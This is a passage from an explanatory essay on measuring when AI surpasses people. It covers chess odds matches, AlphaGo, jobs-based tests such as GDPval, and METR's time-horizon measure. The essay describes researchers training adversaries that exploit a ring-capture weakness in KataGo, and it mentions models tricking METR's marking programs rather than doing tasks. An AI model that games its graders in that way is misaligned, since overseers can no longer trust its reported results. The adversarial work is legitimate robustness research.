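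Even that might not settle the matter, because nearly every game is a draw when both sides make almost no mistakes, and a small human contribution would not show in the results. We may never have a firm date for when human help became worthless in slow chess.

### Three meanings, three dates

| Meaning of "people can no longer compete" | Approximate date in chess | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The machine usually beats the best people | 1997 at the earliest; more safely 2005–2006 | Deep Blue's match; Hydra's win over Adams; Rybka's rating |
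| No person ever wins | After November 2005 | Last win over a leading program in normal tournament conditions |
| A person's help adds nothing | 2010s at tournament speed; 2020s or later with days per move | Freestyle tournaments; correspondence championships |

The first two dates nearly coincide if one sets aside Deep Blue's narrow win, because machines went from a slight edge to dominance in about a year. The third came much later. Between 2006 and 2008, the best player in the world was no match for a good program, but an amateur could still improve on its play. The view that people were finished in chess and the view that they still had a role could therefore both have been right.

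The second meaning is also hard to date because it depends on people continuing to try. Once a human win seemed hopeless, sponsors stopped paying for matches, so the lack of human wins after that is partly due to a lack of serious games.

### Measuring the gap with handicaps

Ratings have the same problem. Elo's formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs. Only games between people and programs can measure the gap between the two groups, and those have almost stopped. Playing more of them on level terms would not help much. A program rated 800 points above a person should score about 99 points in 100 games, and one rated 1,000 points above should score about 99.7, so it would take many hundreds of games to tell the two programs apart.

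A better way to measure the gap between a program and a person is to give the person a head start until the games are close again. In an odds game, the program begins without one of its pieces. The handicap that produces an even score shows how far apart the players are. A knight is a large handicap, because losing one normally decides a game between masters.

Most of the recent results come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, and from versions that volunteers have adapted for odds games. The table gives scores in points, with the program's score first. In "blitz", each player has about three minutes for the whole game, plus a second or two per move.

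| Date | Program starts without | Opponent | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | A knight | David Navara | Mixed, fast | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | A knight | Awonder Liang | Mixed, fast | 9½–4½ |
| Mid-2025 | A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 9½–4½ |
| November 2025 | A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | Slow | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Its queen (opponent lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14–20 |

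The two matches of 2024 are the easiest to compare, because Navara and Liang are grandmasters with almost identical ratings. Leela's score improved from 3–7 to 9½–4½, a gain of about 280 points by the Elo formula. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to replacing the ordinary neural network with one trained specially for odds games. In an unofficial match in 2024, with fifteen minutes per player, the specialised network won 14 of 18 games against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

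Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, describes three matches between the chess program Leela and Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world. Nakamura drew the match in which Leela played without its queen, at a speed even faster than blitz. He then lost 14–2 when it played without a knight, and lost again when it played without a rook, winning two of fourteen games. Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs at home, knew of nobody who had even drawn a match at rook odds at the same speed.

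The program did less well in slow games. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), players had ninety minutes each plus thirty seconds a move, with prize money and supervision against cheating. The program moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. It won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, and a score of 22 out of 31 adds 155 points by the formula above, so the program performed at 2321, about the level of a good master. With the same handicap, it had performed at 2909 against top grandmasters at blitz. Giving people time to think lowered the program's performance rating by almost 600 points.

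In the 2026 games, the program played with a larger handicap, giving up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to make a winning score against it over thirty consecutive blitz games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds before anyone succeeded. Xiong won the prize after a losing first day, with a total score of 20–14 including that day. The runner-up scored 25–32, and nobody else came close to an even score.

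These results can be combined using Kaufman's rough values, which count a particular pawn as 1, a knight as about 3, a rook as 4 and a queen as 8. Giving up a queen for a knight is therefore a handicap of about 5. In blitz, the fair handicap for the very best players seems to lie between 4 and 5. In slow games, Kaufman expects a player rated about 2600 to score evenly at knight odds, which implies that the world's best should win and that their fair handicap is below 3. These figures are approximate, partly because the queen-for-knight version used a network trained for rook odds and would probably improve with its own network.

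Odds games also reward making play difficult for a human opponent, which is slightly different from playing good chess. The special versions avoid exchanging pieces and keep positions complicated, so that a person with limited time will eventually make a mistake. The Jerusalem players who won games all had accuracy scores of at least 97% on the website where they played, and some who lost had scored above 90%. One amateur in the discussion of Nakamura's match drew five of fourteen games at rook odds, several of them by locking the position and moving the king back and forth. The handicap measures how far a particular program can outplay people who are trying to beat it in a given time, which is closer to the competition threshold than a rating is.

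### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and AI Impacts (2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner level to superhuman.

The final advance in Go was quick. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, 4–1. It then won sixty fast online games against leading professionals without a loss, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. Lee's win in the fourth game of their match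 was the only one by a top professional against AlphaGo in an official match.

In about a year, Go programs went from usually beating people to always beating them. Go players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player gets at the start. Some professionals had believed that a perfect player could give them only one or two stones, but they raised their estimate to three or four after AlphaGo.

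### How an inferior player beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates the best next move and the chance of winning from a given position, and a search then checks possible continuations. Increasing the number of positions it examines for each move, called *visits*, makes it stronger. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits it is already much better than any person.

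They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. While searching for a move, it could query the copy it was playing to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules used for computer Go gave the adversary more points. This arguably exploited a technicality, and it worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no search. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the adversary lost a thousand games in a row.

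They repeated the training against this repaired version and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A person would see the danger and save the stones. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

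This adversary won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of fifty games with ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary is a bad Go player that amateurs beat easily. By the Elo formula, its 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, which is far stronger than the best professionals, who are themselves far stronger than those amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because Elo places all players on a single scale and assumes that the higher-rated player will usually win.

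Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, then studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public Go website, and even won after giving it a head start of nine extra stones. A human professional with that head start would practically never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several other strong programs in the same way.

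"No person ever wins" was thus a fair description of Go for about five years. It stopped being true after a machine found a weakness in KataGo that people could learn to exploit without a machine's help. A spectator could also have improved KataGo's play by pointing out the ring, so human advice still had some value long after people had lost any hope of winning by ordinary play.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

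KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, the old adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired program, and it recovered to a 47% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested whether stronger defences would work. The researchers examined later versions of KataGo that had practised on many more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds of training in which the program learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the program. Finally, they built a new program on a different kind of neural network, a *vision transformer*, in case the weakness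 came from the design that KataGo and similar programs share.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practising on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with new positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
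| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row below the first needed a newly trained or retrained adversary. The repairs worked well against attacks already used on the programs and made new attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, an adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. None of the repairs stopped every new attack, and most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring. To a person, these variations look much alike and are equally easy to avoid.

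One adversary found an unrelated weakness. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from winning them back. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning by self-play is part of the cause. A program that plays only itself rarely faces an opponent who plays badly in a clever way, so it gets little practice at exploiting such play. They think training against many more, and more varied, attacks might eventually work, but in their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took eighteen times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

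### Average and worst case

These experiments separate two quantities that an ordinary match record runs together. Let $s(\pi,\sigma)$ be the expected score of a program $\pi$ against an opponent $\sigma$. Its *average-case* performance over some usual mix of opponents $D$, and its *worst-case* performance, are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}[s(\pi,\sigma)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\sigma}s(\pi,\sigma).$$

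KataGo's average score was close to 1 against people playing normal Go, but about 0.03 against the ring adversary at 4,096 visits. Its true worst-case score could be no higher than that, and would be lower if a better attack exists. More games against professionals would have raised confidence in the average without revealing anything about the worst case. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to study Go, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

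Go programs should have been hard to exploit, because an adversary can only place stones or pass, and training on a competitive game should teach a program to resist hostile opponents. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, so the result doesn't prove that a superhuman chess program has a comparable fault. But it shows that a long run of victories over experts is not enough to rule one out.

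Whether KataGo counts as superhuman depends on the opponent. It is superhuman against people who try to win by playing good moves, but at least the versions that Pelrine beat were not superhuman against an opponent who had studied their faults. That weakness doesn't matter to someone who uses KataGo as a study partner. Someone relying on a machine whose failure would benefit other people would care much more about how it performs against opponents who look for its faults.

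### What a win at a board game supports

Researchers can state claims about superhuman ability exactly in chess and Go because the rules fix the legal moves and the winner, both sides attempt the same task, and a tester can repeat the contest thousands of times. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay on how people use the word, accepts that we can sometimes say clearly whether an AI is superhuman in a case like chess, but argues that many abilities people care about are more like persuasion, where the outcome depends on the listener and there is no agreed score. Even in chess, a full answer has to include the time limit, since a machine playing with a handicap easily beat grandmasters at three minutes, but ordinary masters had a real chance against it with the same handicap at ninety.

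The games support no conclusion about general intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess, and KataGo cannot play it. Deep Blue beat a world champion by searching an enormous number of positions and evaluating them with rules that experts had helped to tune, without the broad, humanlike understanding that some people had expected a machine to need.

A better argument for generality rests on the learning method. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, used one training procedure to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. This is evidence that the procedure is widely useful, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. All three games also have perfect simulators, in which a program can play millions of practice games and learn immediately who won. Most tasks that people are paid to do have neither a perfect simulator nor an undisputed result.

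## The employment test: doing the work people are paid for

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed that a machine should count as having human-level intelligence when it can do the jobs that people do for a living. This standard seems practical because employers already judge whether work is good enough to pay for, but the results depend heavily on how it is worded and tested. Experts' forecasts of when machines will meet two nearly identical versions of the standard differ by 69 years. In the autumn of 2025, the best machines succeeded at from 2.5% to over 70% of paid tasks, depending on who tested them and how.

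### Nilsson's proposal

Nilsson proposed the employment test as a replacement for the Turing test. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his central requirement that AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". His examples, taken from America's Job Bank, a government website for vacancies, include computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) used the same sample and put the full list at more than 1,500 jobs.

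Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody could ever automate all of those jobs. He replied that people do all of them, so "human-level" must mean being able to do them all. That is a good answer, but it compares the machine with people collectively rather than with any one person. MIRI suggested giving the machine a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driving licence, and doubted that any single human could pass a long list of them. A machine that passed Nilsson's test would therefore have a wider range of skills than any person has ever had.

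Few machines will pass outright, so Nilsson proposed to measure progress by a fraction:

$$P=\frac{\text{jobs that machines can do acceptably}}{\text{all jobs on the list}}.$$

The fraction depends on how one counts jobs. The United States has millions of retail salespeople and fewer than 2,000 geographers, yet each occupation is one entry on the list. Weighting occupations by number of workers or by total wages would give different results for the same machine. Majumdar similarly found that a machine's average score depends on the mix of tasks.

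The word "acceptably" also sets a fairly low standard, because a machine could reach 100% by doing every job as well as a mediocre employee. Nilsson later relaxed the test too. According to MIRI, the revised version counts a job if we have the *capability* to automate it, whether or not anyone has done so, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. Testers therefore don't have to wait for employers to automate jobs, but someone has to design all the exams.

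### Other definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. This is a stricter standard than doing a job acceptably, but it covers most work rather than all of it. The definition later mattered commercially because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied some of the companies' rights to the arrival of AGI.

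What counts as "most economically valuable work" also changes as machines improve. Most Americans farmed in 1800, and fewer than 2% do now. Tractors and harvesters outperform people at much of the work that was valuable in 1800, but nobody thinks they are AGI, because the economy now consists mostly of other work. Anyone applying the charter has to choose which year's economy to use for the test.

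In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng proposed a test modelled on hiring a remote worker. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work, which might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with real calls and regular feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

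The judge does not reveal the work in advance, which Ng thinks is essential because companies tend to tune their models, at least indirectly, to published tests. The training period matters too, because most tests of paid work check what a machine can already do, while an employer also cares whether a new recruit can learn. But Ng does not say how many judges or jobs the test requires, and a machine that can learn to answer calls may be unable to learn bookkeeping.

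The research group AI Impacts wrote two definitions intended to be precise enough for a survey of thousands of experts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, call the first *high-level machine intelligence*, which arrives when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, *full automation of labor*, arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Under both definitions, respondents should ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury, and consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

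| Definition | Work the machine must do | Standard | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | The jobs people ordinarily do | Acceptable | Not stated | Included |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than people | Not stated | Not excluded |
| Ng | Several days of work chosen by a judge | As good as a skilled person | Not stated | Excluded |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Every task | Better than workers | Below a worker's | Not excluded |
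| AI Impacts, occupations | Every occupation | Better than workers | Below a worker's | Not excluded |

### Two definitions, 69 years apart

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every *occupation* by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were only a decade apart, 2027 and 2037.

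These answers are hard to reconcile. Suppose that an occupation is simply a set of tasks, and let $t(x)$ be the date when machines can do task $x$ better and more cheaply than people. An occupation $o$ becomes automatable when the last of its tasks does, so

$$T_{\text{occupations}}=\max_{o}\,\max_{x\in o}\,t(x)\;\le\;\max_{x}\,t(x)=T_{\text{tasks}}.$$

Full automation of occupations should come no later than full automation of tasks, but the survey's forecast for occupations was 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

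Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. People may see an occupation as more than its separate tasks. A surgeon, for example, has to decide what to do next and take responsibility for the result, although deciding is arguably a task too. The wording and order of the questions may also have contributed. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think harder about physical work.

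Some respondents also seem quite likely to have answered as if they had been asked when employers *will* replace everyone, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a professional review of such surveys, makes this mistake when it says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment.

The question format also affected the forecasts, even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and their combined answer put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half gave the chance that it would exist after a set number of years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Because the format had such a large effect, I think most of the 69 years reflects confusion about the questions and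 little of it reflects a considered view about jobs.

The forecasts also already look too slow. The same researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. About three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

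AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but as of October 2025 its *FAQ* on the method still listed the results as forthcoming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey of a different panel. In April and May 2026, the institute asked forecasters with strong records and AI experts about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much to run as human labour. It is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard stays fixed, unlike the one in OpenAI's charter.

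The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Multiplying the medians suggests a rough overall chance of about $0.8\times0.5=40\%$ by 2050 and $0.8\times0.75=60\%$ by 2065, which puts the overall even-odds date between those years.

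That is later than the earlier survey's 2047, even though the newer definition excludes physical work and allows the machine to be expensive. The two surveys asked different people, and the newer one also required that a product be on the market and that a majority recognise it as AGI. Still, the later date for an easier target is another sign that such forecasts depend heavily on the wording of the question.

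### Marking real work

Testing a machine on paid work takes skilled people, because no fixed rule determines whether a legal brief or a floor plan is good. *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers 44 mostly computer-based occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. Another expert in the same occupation then compares the professional's version with the machine's, without knowing which is which, and either picks the better one or calls a tie.

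In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It has released stronger models since.

A score of 50% does not mean equality here, because ties count in the machine's favour. If experts call a tie in a share $q$ of comparisons, and a machine's work is otherwise exactly as good as the professional's, its score is

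$$q+\frac{1-q}{2}=\frac{1+q}{2}.$$

With ties in a fifth of comparisons, a machine as good as the professionals would score 60%, because the score counts both wins and ties. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore somewhat worse than the professionals. GPT-5.4 was better than them, unless the experts judged about two thirds or more of the comparisons to be ties.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. They include animation, architectural drawings, video games and audio editing. The average project had taken a freelancer about 29 hours and cost over $600. Human evaluators compare the machine's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as at least as good. The best system at the time, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of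 projects. (An *agent* is a program that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

A third project, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), used a lower standard. Experienced workers gave over 60,000 ratings of how well language models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. Models succeeded at about 60% of the tasks in the spring of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

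| Test | Human time per task | What counts as success | Best or typical result, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | About 1.5 hours | Minimally sufficient text | Over 70% |
| GDPval | About 7 hours on average | As good as an expert's version | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | About 29 hours on average | A client would accept it in place of a freelancer's | 2.5% |

All three results describe systems from roughly the same few months, yet the first could be used to argue that AI can do most office work and the last to argue that the idea is absurd. The success rate falls as the work gets longer, which is the pattern behind METR's time horizon. But length can't be the whole explanation, because freelance projects often involved video, sound or three-dimensional models, which the systems of 2025 handled much less well than text, and a single corrupt file could ruin a project.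 The 2.5% result is also more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of what current agents would achieve.

Mertens and colleagues found that machines mostly improve at this work in "rising tides", with gradual gains across a wide range of tasks, rather than in "crashing waves", in which a machine suddenly becomes able to do a narrow group of tasks. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, with success still meaning minimally sufficient work. The gradual gains are encouraging for Nilsson's fraction, because a measure that rises steadily is more useful than one that stays near zero for years and then jumps.

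These percentages count tasks, whereas Nilsson's fraction counts jobs. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, a machine does each acceptably 83% of the time, and one failure spoils the whole job. If the failures are independent, the machine completes the job acceptably only $0.83^{10}\approx16\%$ of the time. This exaggerates the difficulty, because human workers also make mistakes and usually get the chance to fix them. But it shows how a machine can do most of an occupation's tasks and still be a poor replacement for the person. GDPval also gives the machine complete instructions and one attempt, so it does not test whether the machine would notice that a client had asked for the wrong thing.

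Newer benchmarks focus on agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, according to AGI Society, which took the figures from OpenAI. Neither figure comes with a human score. Astra failed a large part of both tests, but a skilled person might have too, so the scores do not show whether it is better or worse than the people who do such work.

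### Do people still add anything?

In chess, a good program could beat the world champion several years before human advice stopped improving its play. The same two thresholds exist at work. Write $V(H)$ for the value of what people produce alone, $V(M)$ for what machines produce alone, and $V(H,M)$ for what they produce together. Machines win a direct contest when $V(M)>V(H)$. People have nothing left to add only when

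$$V(H,M)-V(M)\le 0.$$

Much of what people add to AI-assisted work at present is checking. In GDPval, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to check a machine's attempt. If a worker lets the machine try first, checks the result and redoes the failures by hand, the expected time in minutes is about

$$109+(1-p)\times404,$$

where $p$ is the machine's success rate, ignoring the few minutes that the machine needs. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a success rate of 38.8%, which gives 356 minutes, a saving of only 12%. At 83% the time falls to 178 minutes. Even a machine that never failed would leave 109 minutes of checking, until someone trusted it enough to stop.

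The formula assumes that the checker spots every failure and leaves good work alone, but people are not very good at this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI, but made the results worse when the AI was better.

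In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the machine 73%, and the two together 69%. The people did have something to contribute. If their errors were independent of the machine's, at least one of the two would have been right in

$$1-(0.45\times0.27)\approx88\%$$

of cases. They couldn't tell when to overrule the machine, so they threw away some of its correct answers. By the formula above, people added less than nothing to this machine, although it was wrong more than a quarter of the time. A tester who finds that human help is worthless may have found a very good machine, or may just have found people who don't know when to trust an ordinary one.

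Most of these experiments predate the use of large language models at work and are now historical. Figures from autumn 2026 cover much more capable systems but measure something different. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's October report on a securities filing. But in a post that month on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had *led* only 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

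The two companies' figures can both be right, because a person can steer a change in which the machine types every line. That change would count towards both Anthropic's 90% and DeepMind's 88%. The figures don't measure how the work would turn out without people. A person who reviews a thousand lines and stops one disastrous change has written almost none of the code but may have contributed most of its value. A person may also approve everything out of habit and add nothing. To find out how much people contribute, a company would have to let machines run some projects alone and compare the results.

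Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a threshold of the first kind. A company reaches it when it would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is the condition $V(M)>V(H)$, and it can hold while people still add a great deal. In November 2026, all of these forecasters expected the threshold to be reached in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. If research follows the pattern of chess, people would then be unable to compete but still able to help for a period, though it might be much shorter than it was in chess.

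### The labour market as judge

Watching whether employers still hire people for a job may be simpler than setting exams, but it is an imperfect test of whether people can still match AI at the work. Employers and customers buy the best value, which is not necessarily the best work, and they may also care who does it.

AI Impacts (2014) describes a machine that replaces every hairdresser because its haircuts, though slightly worse, are so cheap. If this machine counts as human-level, then human-level AI need not match human skill; if it doesn't, machines could replace everyone without ever reaching human level. Another machine might do everything a person can but cost ten billion dollars a year to run. It could not compete with people for any job, despite being at least as capable. AI Impacts therefore separates "human-level at any cost", which matters for what a machine could do, from "human-level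 at human cost", which matters for jobs and wages.

People can also keep a job because customers want a person. Some diners will still prefer human waiters however good the machines are, and AI Impacts thinks it would be silly to deny for that reason that machines had reached human level. The instructions in the expert surveys exclude such advantages. Employment statistics can't, because they count a waiter whom customers prefer for being human the same way as one whose work machines can't match.

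A less obvious reason is comparative advantage, an idea from the economist David Ricardo, which can give people work even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a firm has one machine and one employee, each available for eight hours a day, and must answer 80 customer calls.

| Output per hour | Reports | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 10 |

The machine is ten times as good as the person at reports and twice as good at calls. Working alone, it answers the day's 80 calls in four hours and writes 40 reports in the other four. If the person spends the day answering the calls, the machine can write 80 reports in the full eight hours. Employing someone who is worse at both tasks has doubled the number of reports. Giving the person the calls helps because the machine's advantage is larger at reports. If the person were exactly half as good at both tasks, it would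 not matter who did which.

Foresight Institute concludes that engineers could soften the effect of automation by building robots whose strengths differ from ours. The law does guarantee people something useful to do, but it says nothing about whether the pay is enough to live on. In the example, the person's eight hours replace four hours of machine time. If the firm can rent another machine for $c$ dollars an hour, it will pay the person no more than

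$$w=\frac{10}{20}\,c=\frac{c}{2}$$

an hour. At $50 an hour for the machine, the person can earn up to $25. If the price of machine time falls to $1, the limit is 50 cents. The person's abilities haven't changed, and neither have the machine's. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Foresight Institute quotes, has this outcome in mind when describing machines that do almost all jobs for less than people need to survive.

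Jobs also change while keeping their names. Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, but they are still called engineers, so a count of engineers would not show the change. Call centre work changes in a similar way when a chatbot takes the simple enquiries and passes the difficult ones to staff.

Call centres are a good place to look for the effects of competition, because the work is remote, mostly verbal and what Ng suggests as a test. The workforce data company Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found other customer service, sales or office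 jobs, usually for less pay. So far, employment has grown in the Philippines, where contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association's figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

A 5.3% fall in employment over almost three years could mean that machines have barely started to compete, or that they already do much of the work. Employment is the amount of work customers want multiplied by the human labour each piece takes. If chatbots halved the human time per enquiry while cheaper service led customers to make 90% more enquiries, employment would change by a factor of $0.5\times1.9=0.95$, a fall of 5%. A weak economy could cause the same fall even if hardly anyone used chatbots. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many enquiries chatbots resolve without a person, and how well.

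## METR's time horizon: measuring tasks by how long people need

AI systems tend to succeed less often at paid work as the jobs get longer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, has based a measure on this pattern. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when METR introduced the measure, and 27 hours by November 2026.

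Hours of human work are an easy unit to understand, but a long horizon doesn't show that a machine is better than the people METR timed. To find that out, a tester has to give both the same task and the same amount of time, and the result can depend on how much time they get.

### From timing people to a horizon

METR begins with tasks that a program can mark. The set it released in January 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives examples of the easiest and hardest. The easiest, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest, which takes about 30 hours, is to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows a curved path even when its wheels slip.

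METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with about four attempts per task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as $\sqrt{1\times4}=2$ hours long.

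Each model attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people. METR chooses the *harness*, the software around a model that controls its memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. Reviewers check for runs in which the model tricked the marking program instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, $p$, to the human time, $t$. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

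$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and a larger $\beta$ means that the odds fall faster as tasks get longer. To find the horizon at a probability $q$, one puts $q$ in place of $p(t)$ and solves for the time:

$$h_q=2^{\left(\alpha-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}.$$

At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is simply $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

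OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is a convenient example. METR's original report gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on LessWrong. The two horizons differ by a factor of $137/25\approx5.5$, or about 2.45 doublings. Over that distance the odds fall from 4 to 1, so

$$\beta=\frac{\ln 4}{2.45}\approx0.57,$$

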